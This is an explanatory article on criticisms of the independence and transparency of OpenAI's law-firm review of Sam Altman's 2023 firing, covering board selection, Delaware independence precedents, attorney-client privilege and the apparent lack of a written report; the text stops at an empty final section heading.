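# Independence and transparency criticisms of OpenAI's investigation into the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

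## The firing, the return and the outside review

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the company announced a deal to bring him back. Two directors who joined the board under that deal then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate what had happened. The firm finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings a few paragraphs long and declared full confidence in Altman. Critics have since questioned how independent the review was and why so little of it became public.

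### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Because the work was extremely expensive, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that could take money from Microsoft and other investors. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization.

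OpenAI's board had six members in mid-November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist. The other three did not: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's later documents call these six the prior board. Only D'Angelo was still a director at the end of the month.

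Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to fire Altman. They signed the decision on 16 November, according to The Verge Today (2026), and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors wrote that they had reached this view through a "deliberative review process", but gave no example of anything Altman had said or withheld. In the same announcement, they removed Brockman as chairman but kept him on as an employee, and he resigned.

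While it held office, the prior board never explained in any detail what Altman had not been candid about, though it did say there had been no "malfeasance". Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner still declined to discuss specifics when she spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in December, but said the reason for the firing was a loss of trust and not a worry about AI safety. She gave a fuller account in May 2024, more than two months after the review had closed. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

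### Four days in November

The four directors had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, a post she held for a weekend. On Sunday 19 November Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday the board brought in a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By that evening 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman a few days before, also signed.

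South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (2023) reported that investors, too, were still working for Altman's return, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not stand in the way. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Toner also told the *Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she did not resign at once. She took this as intimidation and answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

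Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman had asked for a board seat, but the outgoing directors refused, according to a *Journal* report cited in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'* (Confino, 2023).

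According to a source cited in Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), the agreement also included a plan for an independent investigation into the events before the firing. Axios did not report which side had asked for it. The investigation came out of a negotiation over who would run OpenAI, and the main dispute, over Altman's job, had been settled in his favor before the lawyers started work.

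Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Altman formally resumed the post on 29 November. In messages that OpenAI published that day, Taylor promised that "an independent committee of the Board" would oversee a review, and Altman told staff that he looked forward to working closely with the three directors on the review and their other tasks. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers were the committee's members, and that it had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin, after interviewing several leading firms.

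### What kind of inquiry it was

The review was an internal investigation, meaning an inquiry into an organisation's own conduct that the organisation commissions and pays for. Such investigations are often carried out by outsiders, typically lawyers who specialise in this work, who collect documents, interview witnesses and report to whoever hired them. Unlike a court or regulator, they cannot compel a former director or employee to talk. OpenAI says that "many" employees, and current and former directors, cooperated.

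A special committee is a small group of directors assigned to handle a single matter, usually to keep other directors with a stake in it from overseeing it. OpenAI's Special Committee hired WilmerHale, heard the firm's briefings and advised the full board to endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The committee was not very separate from the board. The full board had three members, two of whom made up the committee, until OpenAI added three directors, whose election it announced on the day the review ended.

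Attorney-client privilege is a client's legal right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, ordinarily even from an opponent in a lawsuit. Because the right belongs to the client, lawyers who conduct an internal investigation cannot publish their findings without the client's consent. The privilege protects the communications but not the underlying facts, so an old email between Altman and another director does not become privileged because WilmerHale later read it. A client can lose, or waive, the privilege, usually by showing the protected material to outsiders. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to publish little even when the findings favour it.

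WilmerHale finished its review on 8 March 2024. OpenAI said in its summary that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and that its central finding was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the prior board. With the same announcement, Altman regained the board seat that the November settlement had denied him.

### What came after

On 26 May 2024 *The Economist* published an article by Toner and McCauley, who stood by their decision to fire Altman and cited the board's duty to protect the company's "public-interest mission" (quoted in The Star, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, 2024). Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, *Larry Summers steps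 down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, 2025). His resignation was unrelated to the review, but it left Taylor as the only one of the review's two supervisors still on the board.

Two events in the spring of 2026 brought the firing back into the news. The first was a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, that recorded "alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The second was a trial that opened three weeks later in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning the nonprofit into a money-making business behind his back. Toner and McCauley testified about the firing. Toner said by video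 that Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns had been a starting point for the firing, Fortune (2026) reported.

The trial did not settle who had been right in November 2023. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits of his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

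| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI announces that its board has fired Altman |
| 21 November 2023 | OpenAI announces a deal for his return under a new board |
| 8 December 2023 | The Special Committee hires WilmerHale |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI publishes the summary; Altman rejoins the board |
| 26 May 2024 | *The Economist* publishes Toner and McCauley's article |
| 30 May 2024 | Taylor and Summers reply in *The Economist* |
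| 6 April 2026 | Semafor reports on *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman |
| 27 April 2026 | The trial of *Musk v. Altman* begins |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds Musk's claims too late and the judge dismisses them |

### Why outsiders expected an account

Companies fire chief executives fairly often and commonly say little about why, but their directors normally answer to shareholders, who have money at stake and can vote them out. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders above it, and its independent directors held no equity. In the firing announcement, the board described its fundamental responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the company's Charter. The mission, as worded, was meant to serve everyone, but the public had no vote or seat on the board. If such a board does not explain its decisions publicly, it is hard to see who else would be owed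 an explanation.

*We need to democratize AI*, an IAI essay prompted by the firing, argues that accountability is a condition of legitimacy and that OpenAI had no mechanism for it. It objects that four people had made a decision of wide consequence and explained it only "in the vaguest of terms". The essay calls for a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. Its demand for an explanation applied first to the prior board members, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo. It applied to Taylor and Summers only once they took over the board and became responsible for the question of what had gone wrong.

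The new leadership raised expectations somewhat. Taylor wrote on 29 November that stronger governance should let users, customers, employees, partners and "community members" trust OpenAI. Altman wrote of working with the directors "so everyone can be confident in the stability of OpenAI", and he welcomed "the board's independent review of all recent events" in a post that WRAL TechWire (2023) quoted. Neither man promised in those statements to publish a report. A duty to a mission does not by itself create a legal duty to disclose, and someone could argue that the board served the mission best by ending the crisis quickly and saying little. But if a review is meant partly to build public trust, it has to give the public some reason to trust it.

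Critics of the review tend to conflate two complaints. One is about independence, or whether the people who ran or supervised the investigation had ties or interests that could sway the result. Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the same settlement that restored Altman, and they oversaw an inquiry that could have shown his restoration to be a mistake. The other complaint is about transparency, or how much of WilmerHale's findings and the evidence behind them reached the rest of the board, the staff and the public.

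Either complaint could be right without the other, since a committee can publish or withhold its findings whether or not it is independent. They also require different evidence. The complaint about independence depends on how Taylor and Summers came to their posts and what they stood to gain or lose, and the one about transparency on what form the findings took and who received them. The two are connected, though, because readers of a full report could have checked the committee's conclusions against the evidence, whatever they thought of the committee. With only a summary, they had to rely much more on the two men's judgement.

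## Who chose and supervised the investigators

### Picking the new directors

Sitting directors of OpenAI's nonprofit elected new ones, so the prior board formally elected Taylor and Summers. The two pointed to this in their May 2024 reply in *The Economist*, writing that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker*, however, says they were chosen in close conversation with Altman. These accounts could both be true, because the board could have invited people whom someone else had suggested.

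The best evidence is a thread of text messages from 21 November 2023, the day of the settlement, between Altman and three Microsoft executives: chief executive Satya Nadella, chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Brad Smith, the president and top lawyer. The thread later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported on it before the trial, when the names of the rejected candidates were still redacted.

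That morning Altman thought a five-member board was likely. Shear, the interim chief executive, was talking to the remaining directors. Altman told Nadella that Summers was confirmed and that the other places were "still up in air", then asked whether a certain person would be acceptable. Nadella answered "No", and they discussed more names. By evening Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation into his firing.

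The messages therefore support Farrow's description, and in one respect they are worse for OpenAI than his account. Altman proposed the directors and also suggested that Taylor run the inquiry into Altman's own conduct. Taylor later ran it with Summers.

Smith called Summers mercurial and thought the choice too risky, warning Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him", added that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with the arrangement. His reply reads more like a concession than a message about a judge he had handpicked, though he had already spoken with Summers and come away fairly reassured. When the deal was done, Altman announced that he would return "with the new board and w satya's support", in a post that Microsoft (2023) republished.

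The thread also includes only one side of the bargaining. GeekWire's account of it has no messages from Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo, and GeekWire cautioned that the exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. So it is hard to know whether Altman came up with the three names or was passing on an offer from the prior board. If he was passing on an offer, his "proposal" was a request for his main backer to agree to a deal. A mix of the two seems likely, given that Shear was in talks with the directors that same day.

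Microsoft's part is clearer. After Nadella testified at the trial, GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* supplied many of the missing names. Scott's "strong, strong no" was for Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged that he had objected to her and to the former Amazon director Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also testified that Altman had started the discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of those suggestions came from a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

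A large investor could reasonably want this, but it is a poor test for someone about to supervise an investigation. In GeekWire's account of the thread, the executives discuss whether candidates are calm, practical and free of links to rivals, but not whether they could judge Altman impartially. One of the people Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined the board as the review ended, so she had no part in supervising it.

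Toner and McCauley, who were leaving the board, bargained from a weak position because the staff were in revolt, but they also got something out of the negotiation. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, written just after the settlement, judged that for all its failures the prior board had apparently succeeded in putting a new governance structure in place. That structure kept Altman and Brockman off the board and D'Angelo on it, and the three directors would appoint up to six more.

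Altman's role in choosing Taylor and Summers might matter less because his opponents also agreed to them. Parties to an arbitration commonly help choose the arbitrator, and people don't consider the arbitrator biased for that reason. Unlike arbitrators, though, Taylor and Summers stayed on to run OpenAI alongside Altman, while three of the four directors who had opposed him left.

### From the board to the law firm

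After the settlement, Taylor and Summers took part in every step except the investigating itself.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Electing the new directors | The prior board, after negotiations involving Altman |
| Forming the Special Committee | The new board: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo |
| Interviewing law firms, hiring Sahni and Levin, and giving them their task | Taylor and Summers |
| Collecting documents and interviewing witnesses | WilmerHale |
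| Receiving the findings | Taylor and Summers |
| Recommending that the board endorse Altman's rehiring | Taylor and Summers |
| Endorsing it | The full board |

The plan for the committee seems to have changed slightly in its first days. In the messages that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman told staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee the review. By 8 December, the committee was only Taylor and Summers. Taylor's update that day did not explain D'Angelo's absence, but an obvious reason is that he had voted for the firing. He was therefore a witness, and witnesses should not supervise the inquiry they are part of.

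However, leaving D'Angelo off the committee that chose the lawyers and received their findings limited his value as a safeguard. Defenders of the review can point to him as someone who could have objected to a whitewash, since he was the only remaining director who had overseen Altman before the firing. But he became involved only at the end, when the recommendation went to the full board.

D'Angelo's agreement in March 2024 still carries some weight. Taylor said that month that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The same announcement lists D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers as the current directors, so D'Angelo presumably endorsed a man he had voted to dismiss less than four months before. The evidence might have changed his mind, or he might have decided that a second upheaval would be worse than keeping Altman, whatever he had done. D'Angelo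 had helped negotiate Altman's return in November, before WilmerHale had reviewed any evidence.

In an internal investigation, the client also sets the scope. OpenAI describes the assignment as a review of the events concerning the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November and Altman's termination as chief executive. That is narrower than a general inquiry into how Altman ran the company. But OpenAI also says that the committee gave WilmerHale the "resources and authority" for a comprehensive review, and that the firm looked at issues it had identified itself as well as those that people had brought to the prior board. If so, Sahni and Levin had some freedom to pursue what they found. OpenAI has not published their engagement letter, which would show how much freedom they had.

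Altman had no vote in choosing or supervising the investigators, because the November deal kept him off the board until the review was over. This helped protect the review's independence, and many chief executives keep their board seats while under investigation. But he ran the company throughout, and the OpenAI employees whom WilmerHale wanted to interview worked for him. Anyone with a complaint about Altman had to decide whether to take it to lawyers whose client had already reinstated him.

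### What the supervisors had at stake

Taylor and Summers could have found against Altman, despite the complaint that they owed their seats to the deal that restored him. Their seats did not legally depend on his job, so they could have dismissed him and remained directors if they had concluded that the prior board was right.

In practice, a new board that reopened the question of whether Altman should lead OpenAI would have risked another staff revolt like the one in November 2023. Taylor and Summers had joined to end the crisis, and only a review that supported Altman was sure to prevent it from resuming.

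But anyone would have felt that pressure. A retired judge with no connection to Altman would also have known what happened the last time a board removed him. So part of this complaint is about OpenAI's situation, which different directors would not have changed. Giving the final decision to people outside the company might have helped a little, since they would not have had to run it afterwards.

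Taylor's message to staff on 29 November is harder to defend. He wrote that the board was "thrilled" to have Altman, Murati and Brockman back together leading the company. Nine days later he announced the lawyers who would examine why Altman had lost the job. A judge who had greeted one of the parties like that would have to step aside. As the new chairman, Taylor had good reason to reassure frightened employees, and a friendly welcome is not a finding of fact. But he could have said instead that Altman was returning as chief executive and that the board would form its view after the review.

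Altman's message of the same day is weaker evidence that Taylor and Summers had been working on his side. He thanked them, along with Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky and the former OpenAI director Will Hurd, for putting their lives on hold during the crisis, but he also thanked Toner and McCauley, who were not his allies, for "investing a huge amount of effort".

Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, also co-founded Sierra, a startup that sells AI customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. Sierra launched publicly in February 2024, while WilmerHale was still investigating. Taylor therefore had a company that bought from OpenAI and could end up competing with it. He has said he would recuse himself from decisions where the two companies' interests conflict.

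Recusal is a sensible way to handle a contract or a product decision, but it does not fully address the worry about the review, because Taylor did not recuse himself from that. Still, the link between Sierra and the review is weak. Sierra could have bought OpenAI's models whoever was chief executive. The tie would matter much more if Altman had personally been in a position to do Taylor favors and had done so, but no evidence of that has emerged. How the committee was formed and what its chairman had already said are stronger grounds for criticizing it than the Sierra link.

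### The Oracle test

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, have ruled on when directors on a special committee are independent enough to judge their colleagues. The best-known ruling is *In re Oracle Derivative Litigation* (2003). Oracle shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, accusing several directors, including chief executive Larry Ellison, of selling shares on inside information. Oracle set up a committee of two directors to decide whether the suit should go ahead, and after a long investigation they recommended dropping it.

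Both men were professors at Stanford. One of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, also taught there and had once taught one of them. Another, Donald Lucas, was an alumnus who had made large donations to the university, and Ellison had donated and considered giving much more. The judge, Leo Strine, held that the two professors had not proved they could decide with only the company's interests in mind, though he did not accuse them of bad faith. He wrote that "Homo sapiens is not merely *homo economicus*," meaning that more than money could sway them.

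No court has applied this test to OpenAI's Special Committee. It would not fit perfectly, because Strine was considering a committee's request to dismiss a lawsuit, and Taylor and Summers never asked a judge for anything. The test is still useful for judging which replies to the critics are strong.

In the Oracle case, the committee had the burden of proving that it was independent. Strine was also troubled that the committee's report left out several of the Stanford ties, which the shareholders' lawyers later uncovered. OpenAI's disclosure was also poor. Taylor promised "an independent committee" in November 2023, but OpenAI's later announcements do not mention that Altman had proposed both members to Microsoft. The public learned this more than two years later, from exhibits in a lawsuit.

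Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the firing, which their defenders treat as an important point in their favor. Independence required this, and D'Angelo could not have met the requirement. But it removes only one source of bias. The Oracle professors had also joined the board after the events they were investigating, and the court still did not find them independent.

Showing that Taylor and Summers did not depend on Altman for money would not be enough to establish their independence either. Strine accepted that the professors, who had tenure, did not depend financially on the directors they were investigating. He was concerned about how hard it would be for them to accuse a colleague and important donors of something as serious as insider trading. Taylor and Summers faced a similar difficulty because they had to consider whether a chief executive they were working with almost daily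 had deceived his previous board.

The comparison favors the committee on personal ties. The Stanford connections went back years and involved institutions that the professors cared about. Nothing that deep has come to light between Altman and either supervisor. The public record mainly shows that Altman spoke with Summers and proposed both men as directors. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director does not lose his independence merely because a controlling figure put him on the board. Altman was not a controlling shareholder, and the prior board had to agree to the appointments.

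A judge applying Oracle might therefore rule either way. The committee would probably have struggled on the public record, though, because it would have had to prove its independence and has disclosed little. A full account of its dealings with Altman in November 2023 might have helped its case or defeated it.

Failing the test would not mean that Taylor and Summers reached the wrong conclusion. Strine refused to defer to Oracle's committee because it had not proved its independence, so the case continued and the court examined the claims itself. In 2004 he ruled for the accused directors before any trial, much the same result the committee had recommended.

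### WilmerHale's own position

Few of these objections concern the law firm. Altman did not hire WilmerHale, and he is not known to have suggested it. Sahni was a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan who was about to become the firm's managing partner, and Levin was a senior partner in New York. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) lists clients of the firm including Meta and Purdue Pharma, but mentions no earlier work for OpenAI or Altman. A news story could easily miss such work, so this is only modest evidence that the firm had no earlier ties to either.

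The "debacle" in that headline was a congressional hearing on antisemitism, held three days before OpenAI announced that it had chosen WilmerHale. The firm had prepared the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for the hearing. Their legalistic answers caused an outcry, and Penn's president resigned within days. The episode raised doubts about the firm's advice in a crisis. It has no bearing on whether the firm's lawyers could assess Altman's conduct fairly, though it gave the firm a reason to want its next prominent assignment to go well.

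It is less clear what "well" means, because commentators saw different purposes in the investigation. James Park, a professor of corporate law at UCLA, told Bloomberg Law that it would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor in private practice, thought it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Reassuring findings could serve both purposes. If the lawyers had found something damning, the two purposes would have conflicted, and Taylor and Summers would have had to choose between them.

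Gaugush made his remark in December 2023, before there were any findings, so it is not evidence that WilmerHale was lenient with anyone. It applies to much of the investigative work that law firms do. A client that is satisfied with one investigation may hire the same firm for the next. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that such investigations generally aim to identify compliance failures and to prevent challenges over a board's inaction. The firm does this work for the client, although doing it properly requires being honest about bad news.

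Taylor and Summers called WilmerHale "a prestigious law firm" when they defended the review in *The Economist*. A firm's prestige gives some assurance that competent people read the documents and asked the witnesses sensible questions, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the people who instructed the firm. In Oracle, the shareholders did not challenge the independence of the committee's law firm, and the committee still failed the independence test. Sahni and Levin could establish a good deal about what Altman had told the prior board, but Taylor and Summers had to decide whether he should keep his job.

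## Oral briefings instead of a written report

WilmerHale gave Taylor and Summers its findings in spoken briefings. OpenAI wrote in the summary at the time that the firm had briefed the committee "several times on the progress and conclusions of the review", but did not say whether the lawyers had also written a report. For two years, most people outside the company assumed they had.

### Who heard what

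In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that WilmerHale had produced no written report. In a podcast interview, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said the two reporters had confirmed that the findings were "kept to oral briefings". He also said that the directors who fired Altman had demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving, so they were off the board before there were any results.

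The *New Yorker* article also quoted defenders of the review. One director saw "no need for a formal written report", and lawyers involved in the review called it "independent, careful, comprehensive". The director's reply is probably the best evidence that Farrow and Marantz were right that there was no written report, since someone defending the review would hardly justify the lack of a report if one existed. The lawyers may still have spoken from slides or an outline, which the director might not have considered a "formal" report. They must also have taken notes of dozens of interviews, which WilmerHale presumably still has.

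It is much less clear how the findings reached D'Angelo, then the only director not on the committee. OpenAI wrote that Taylor and Summers made their recommendation "after reviewing the WilmerHale findings" and that the board acted on "the record developed by WilmerHale". Both phrases suggest written material, but neither necessarily refers to it. D'Angelo may have received a full briefing from the lawyers or a short summary from his two colleagues. There was some paperwork, as the exhibits listed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) include "the resolutions to be adopted", presumably by OpenAI's board. The order does not specify whose resolutions they were or what they contained.

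Accounts conflict on whether the directors who joined later, starting with Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo on 8 March 2024, received the briefing. When Farrow asked whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received it, Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the *New Yorker* article, in which a person with direct knowledge of the situation calls Altman's answer "an absolute, outright lie".

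Farrow allowed that someone might have misinformed Altman, which is possible because Altman was the subject of the review and should not have been in the room when the lawyers presented it. His accuser is also anonymous. But Farrow told The Verge that some board members were already complaining that the briefing should have happened, so at least some later directors probably never got one, though others may have. The three directors elected on 8 March joined on the day the board closed the matter, so they had no vote left that required knowing the findings.

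OpenAI's employees seem to have received the same text as the public. Many current and former employees, some of whom may well have been witnesses in the investigation, told *The New Yorker* that the lack of disclosure had shocked them.

Reporters learned slightly more from a video call with Taylor and Altman than from the published summary. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor said the review had found a breakdown of trust between the prior board and "Sam and Greg", and had concluded that the board "acted in good faith". In the published summary, OpenAI described a loss of trust in Altman only. It wrote that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion" but did not mention good faith.

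The second difference matters because a board can have the discretion to fire someone and still use it in bad faith. With a written report, someone could check whether Taylor was paraphrasing loosely or passing on a real finding that OpenAI left out of the summary.

### The report that people thought existed

In December 2023 Bloomberg Law called it a "key question" whether WilmerHale would write a report at all. By March 2024 journalists were writing as if it had. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had not published it. The Associated Press wrote in *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, that the company "did not release the full report". Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) was more careful, mentioning only a summary "of the investigation" and predicting that Altman's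 critics would be disappointed to get nothing else. Lawyers sometimes call a spoken presentation a report, so the other two outlets were not exactly wrong, but most readers would have pictured a document.

Critics also assumed that there was a written report. One commenter, who posted the long *An OA update* on the forum LessWrong, put the chance that the "full unexpurgated" report would stay unreleased at 85%, and claimed the prediction as a success when only the summary came out. The commenter considered the investigation a whitewash and expected OpenAI to bury the report, but never raised the possibility that no written report existed.

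Shortly before the 2026 trial, people still believed that a written report existed. That February, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, stated that OpenAI "has not made the report public". OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that a report existed, but it did publish what it called a "summary of findings", which naturally led people to assume there was a longer text.

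After the 2026 reporting indicated that no written report existed, critics could no longer sensibly ask OpenAI to release one. A confidential report could have been released years later, for instance when the lawsuits were over or a new chairman took a different view, but OpenAI's board would now have to ask WilmerHale to write one from old notes or start a new investigation. Some directors seem to have considered a new investigation. In the *New Yorker* passage that thezvi quotes, they said that continuing doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

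### What privilege protects and how a company loses it

Jason de Bretteville told Bloomberg Law that boards like to use law firms for investigations because attorney-client privilege covers the problems the lawyers find. He added that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

The main American precedent is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to get business. Its general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed many of them. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes. The Supreme Court held that the managers' answers were privileged because the managers gave them to the company's lawyers, on their superiors' orders, so that the company could get legal advice. It rejected a lower court's ruling that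 the privilege covered only the senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice.

The government could still ask the same managers about the payments. Upjohn had reported some of them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, but still kept the questionnaires private. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, gives some protection to material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, including interview notes.

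OpenAI had several reasons to worry about losing these protections. If a company shows a privileged report to a regulator to seem cooperative, most American courts will let private opponents obtain it too. The federal appeals court that covers California took that position in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A company can also waive privilege by using its lawyers' findings as a defence in court while refusing to let the other side examine them. Before the 2026 trial, Musk complained of something similar, which he called "selective privilege disclosures".

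OpenAI also faced some risk that a court would find the review had never been privileged. The same appeals court held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that when a communication has both a legal and a business purpose, privilege depends on the primary one. Taylor and Summers wanted legal advice, but they also had to decide who should run the company and reassure its employees. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the legal purpose was primary, but a court might have disagreed.

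If privilege fails, an opponent will want the written report first. It puts the events in order, identifies the witnesses, shows which of them the lawyers believed, and may contain admissions of mistakes that a plaintiff can read to a jury. Without it, the opponent has to reconstruct the events from emails and depositions.

By the time WilmerHale finished its investigation, OpenAI faced lawsuits and government inquiries. *The New York Times* sued it over copyright in December 2023, and in January the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to provide information about their partnership. On 28 February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was examining Altman's internal communications as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had misled its investors. Musk sued the company and Altman in a California state court the next day, eight days before WilmerHale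 finished. The copyright case had little to do with Altman's honesty, but the SEC would have been very interested in a report on whether he had been candid with his board.

### Does privilege justify writing nothing?

A lawyer's written report to a client is just as privileged as a spoken one. The questionnaires in *Upjohn*, for example, were written. Privilege therefore gives OpenAI a good reason to keep a report from outsiders, but not, by itself, a reason to avoid writing one. The case for having no written report also assumes that the privilege might fail and that a document would then do more damage than people's memories.

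This advantage is real but limited, because courts have also found waiver where lawyers only spoke. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a law firm had given SEC staff oral summaries of its witness interviews without handing over the notes. A federal magistrate judge in Florida saw little difference between summarizing the interviews aloud and handing over the notes, and ordered the firm to give the notes to the people the SEC was suing. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a Delaware court held that a special committee at the chipmaker Maxim had waived privilege when it gave the board an oral presentation that directors under suspicion attended with their personal lawyers.

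The problem at Maxim came from who was present, and OpenAI could have avoided it quite easily. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo were neither suspects nor outsiders. A company can only receive legal advice through people such as its directors, so briefing the three in full, or giving them a report to read, would not ordinarily have waived privilege. If nobody briefed them, privilege is a poor explanation for that.

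A better argument for keeping the findings oral is that Altman was about to rejoin the board, and Delaware gives directors a broad right to inspect a corporation's records. He could have used that right to seek a written report of what named employees, who still worked for him, had said about him. This is a serious concern because witnesses may speak less freely if they expect their chief executive to read what they said.

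But it is only a reason to handle a written report carefully. WilmerHale could have kept the only copy and referred to witnesses by number, and Delaware courts generally let a special committee withhold its legal advice from a director whose interests conflict with its work. It is also unclear how much the investigators did to protect witnesses. *An OA update* relays a claim that they were not offering confidentiality. This is hearsay from an online comment and deserves little weight, but if it is right, concern for witnesses probably wasn't why there was no written report.

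Delaware court decisions also give boards reasons to keep written records. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held that directors had not properly informed themselves when they approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without any documents. Taylor and Summers were in a far better position, with several briefings over three months. *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), which set the procedure that Oracle's committee later followed, is closer to their situation. It requires a committee that wants a judge to dismiss a shareholders' suit to submit "a thorough written record of the investigation". OpenAI's committee never went to court, so the rule did not bind it. But judges want to see that record before they defer to directors who have investigated a colleague, and OpenAI was asking the public for much the same deference.

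Nine days after the *Journal*'s story about the SEC, OpenAI published several of WilmerHale's conclusions, including that the firing did not arise from concerns about the company's statements to investors. Publishing a conclusion is less risky than publishing the evidence for it, and OpenAI's lawyers may have thought hard about how much to disclose. But the company evidently accepted some legal risk when the findings were helpful.

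Farrow said that many of the legal experts he spoke to found the lack of a written report extraordinary. That may be a bit strong, since oral reports are fairly common in corporate practice, and a cautious lawyer could have recommended one in March 2024 without wanting to hide anything. But an oral report was an odd choice for an inquiry that was supposed to help restore trust. Before WilmerHale had found anything, James Park warned in Bloomberg Law that if the company were secretive it would "seem like they have something to hide".

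### What the missing document costs

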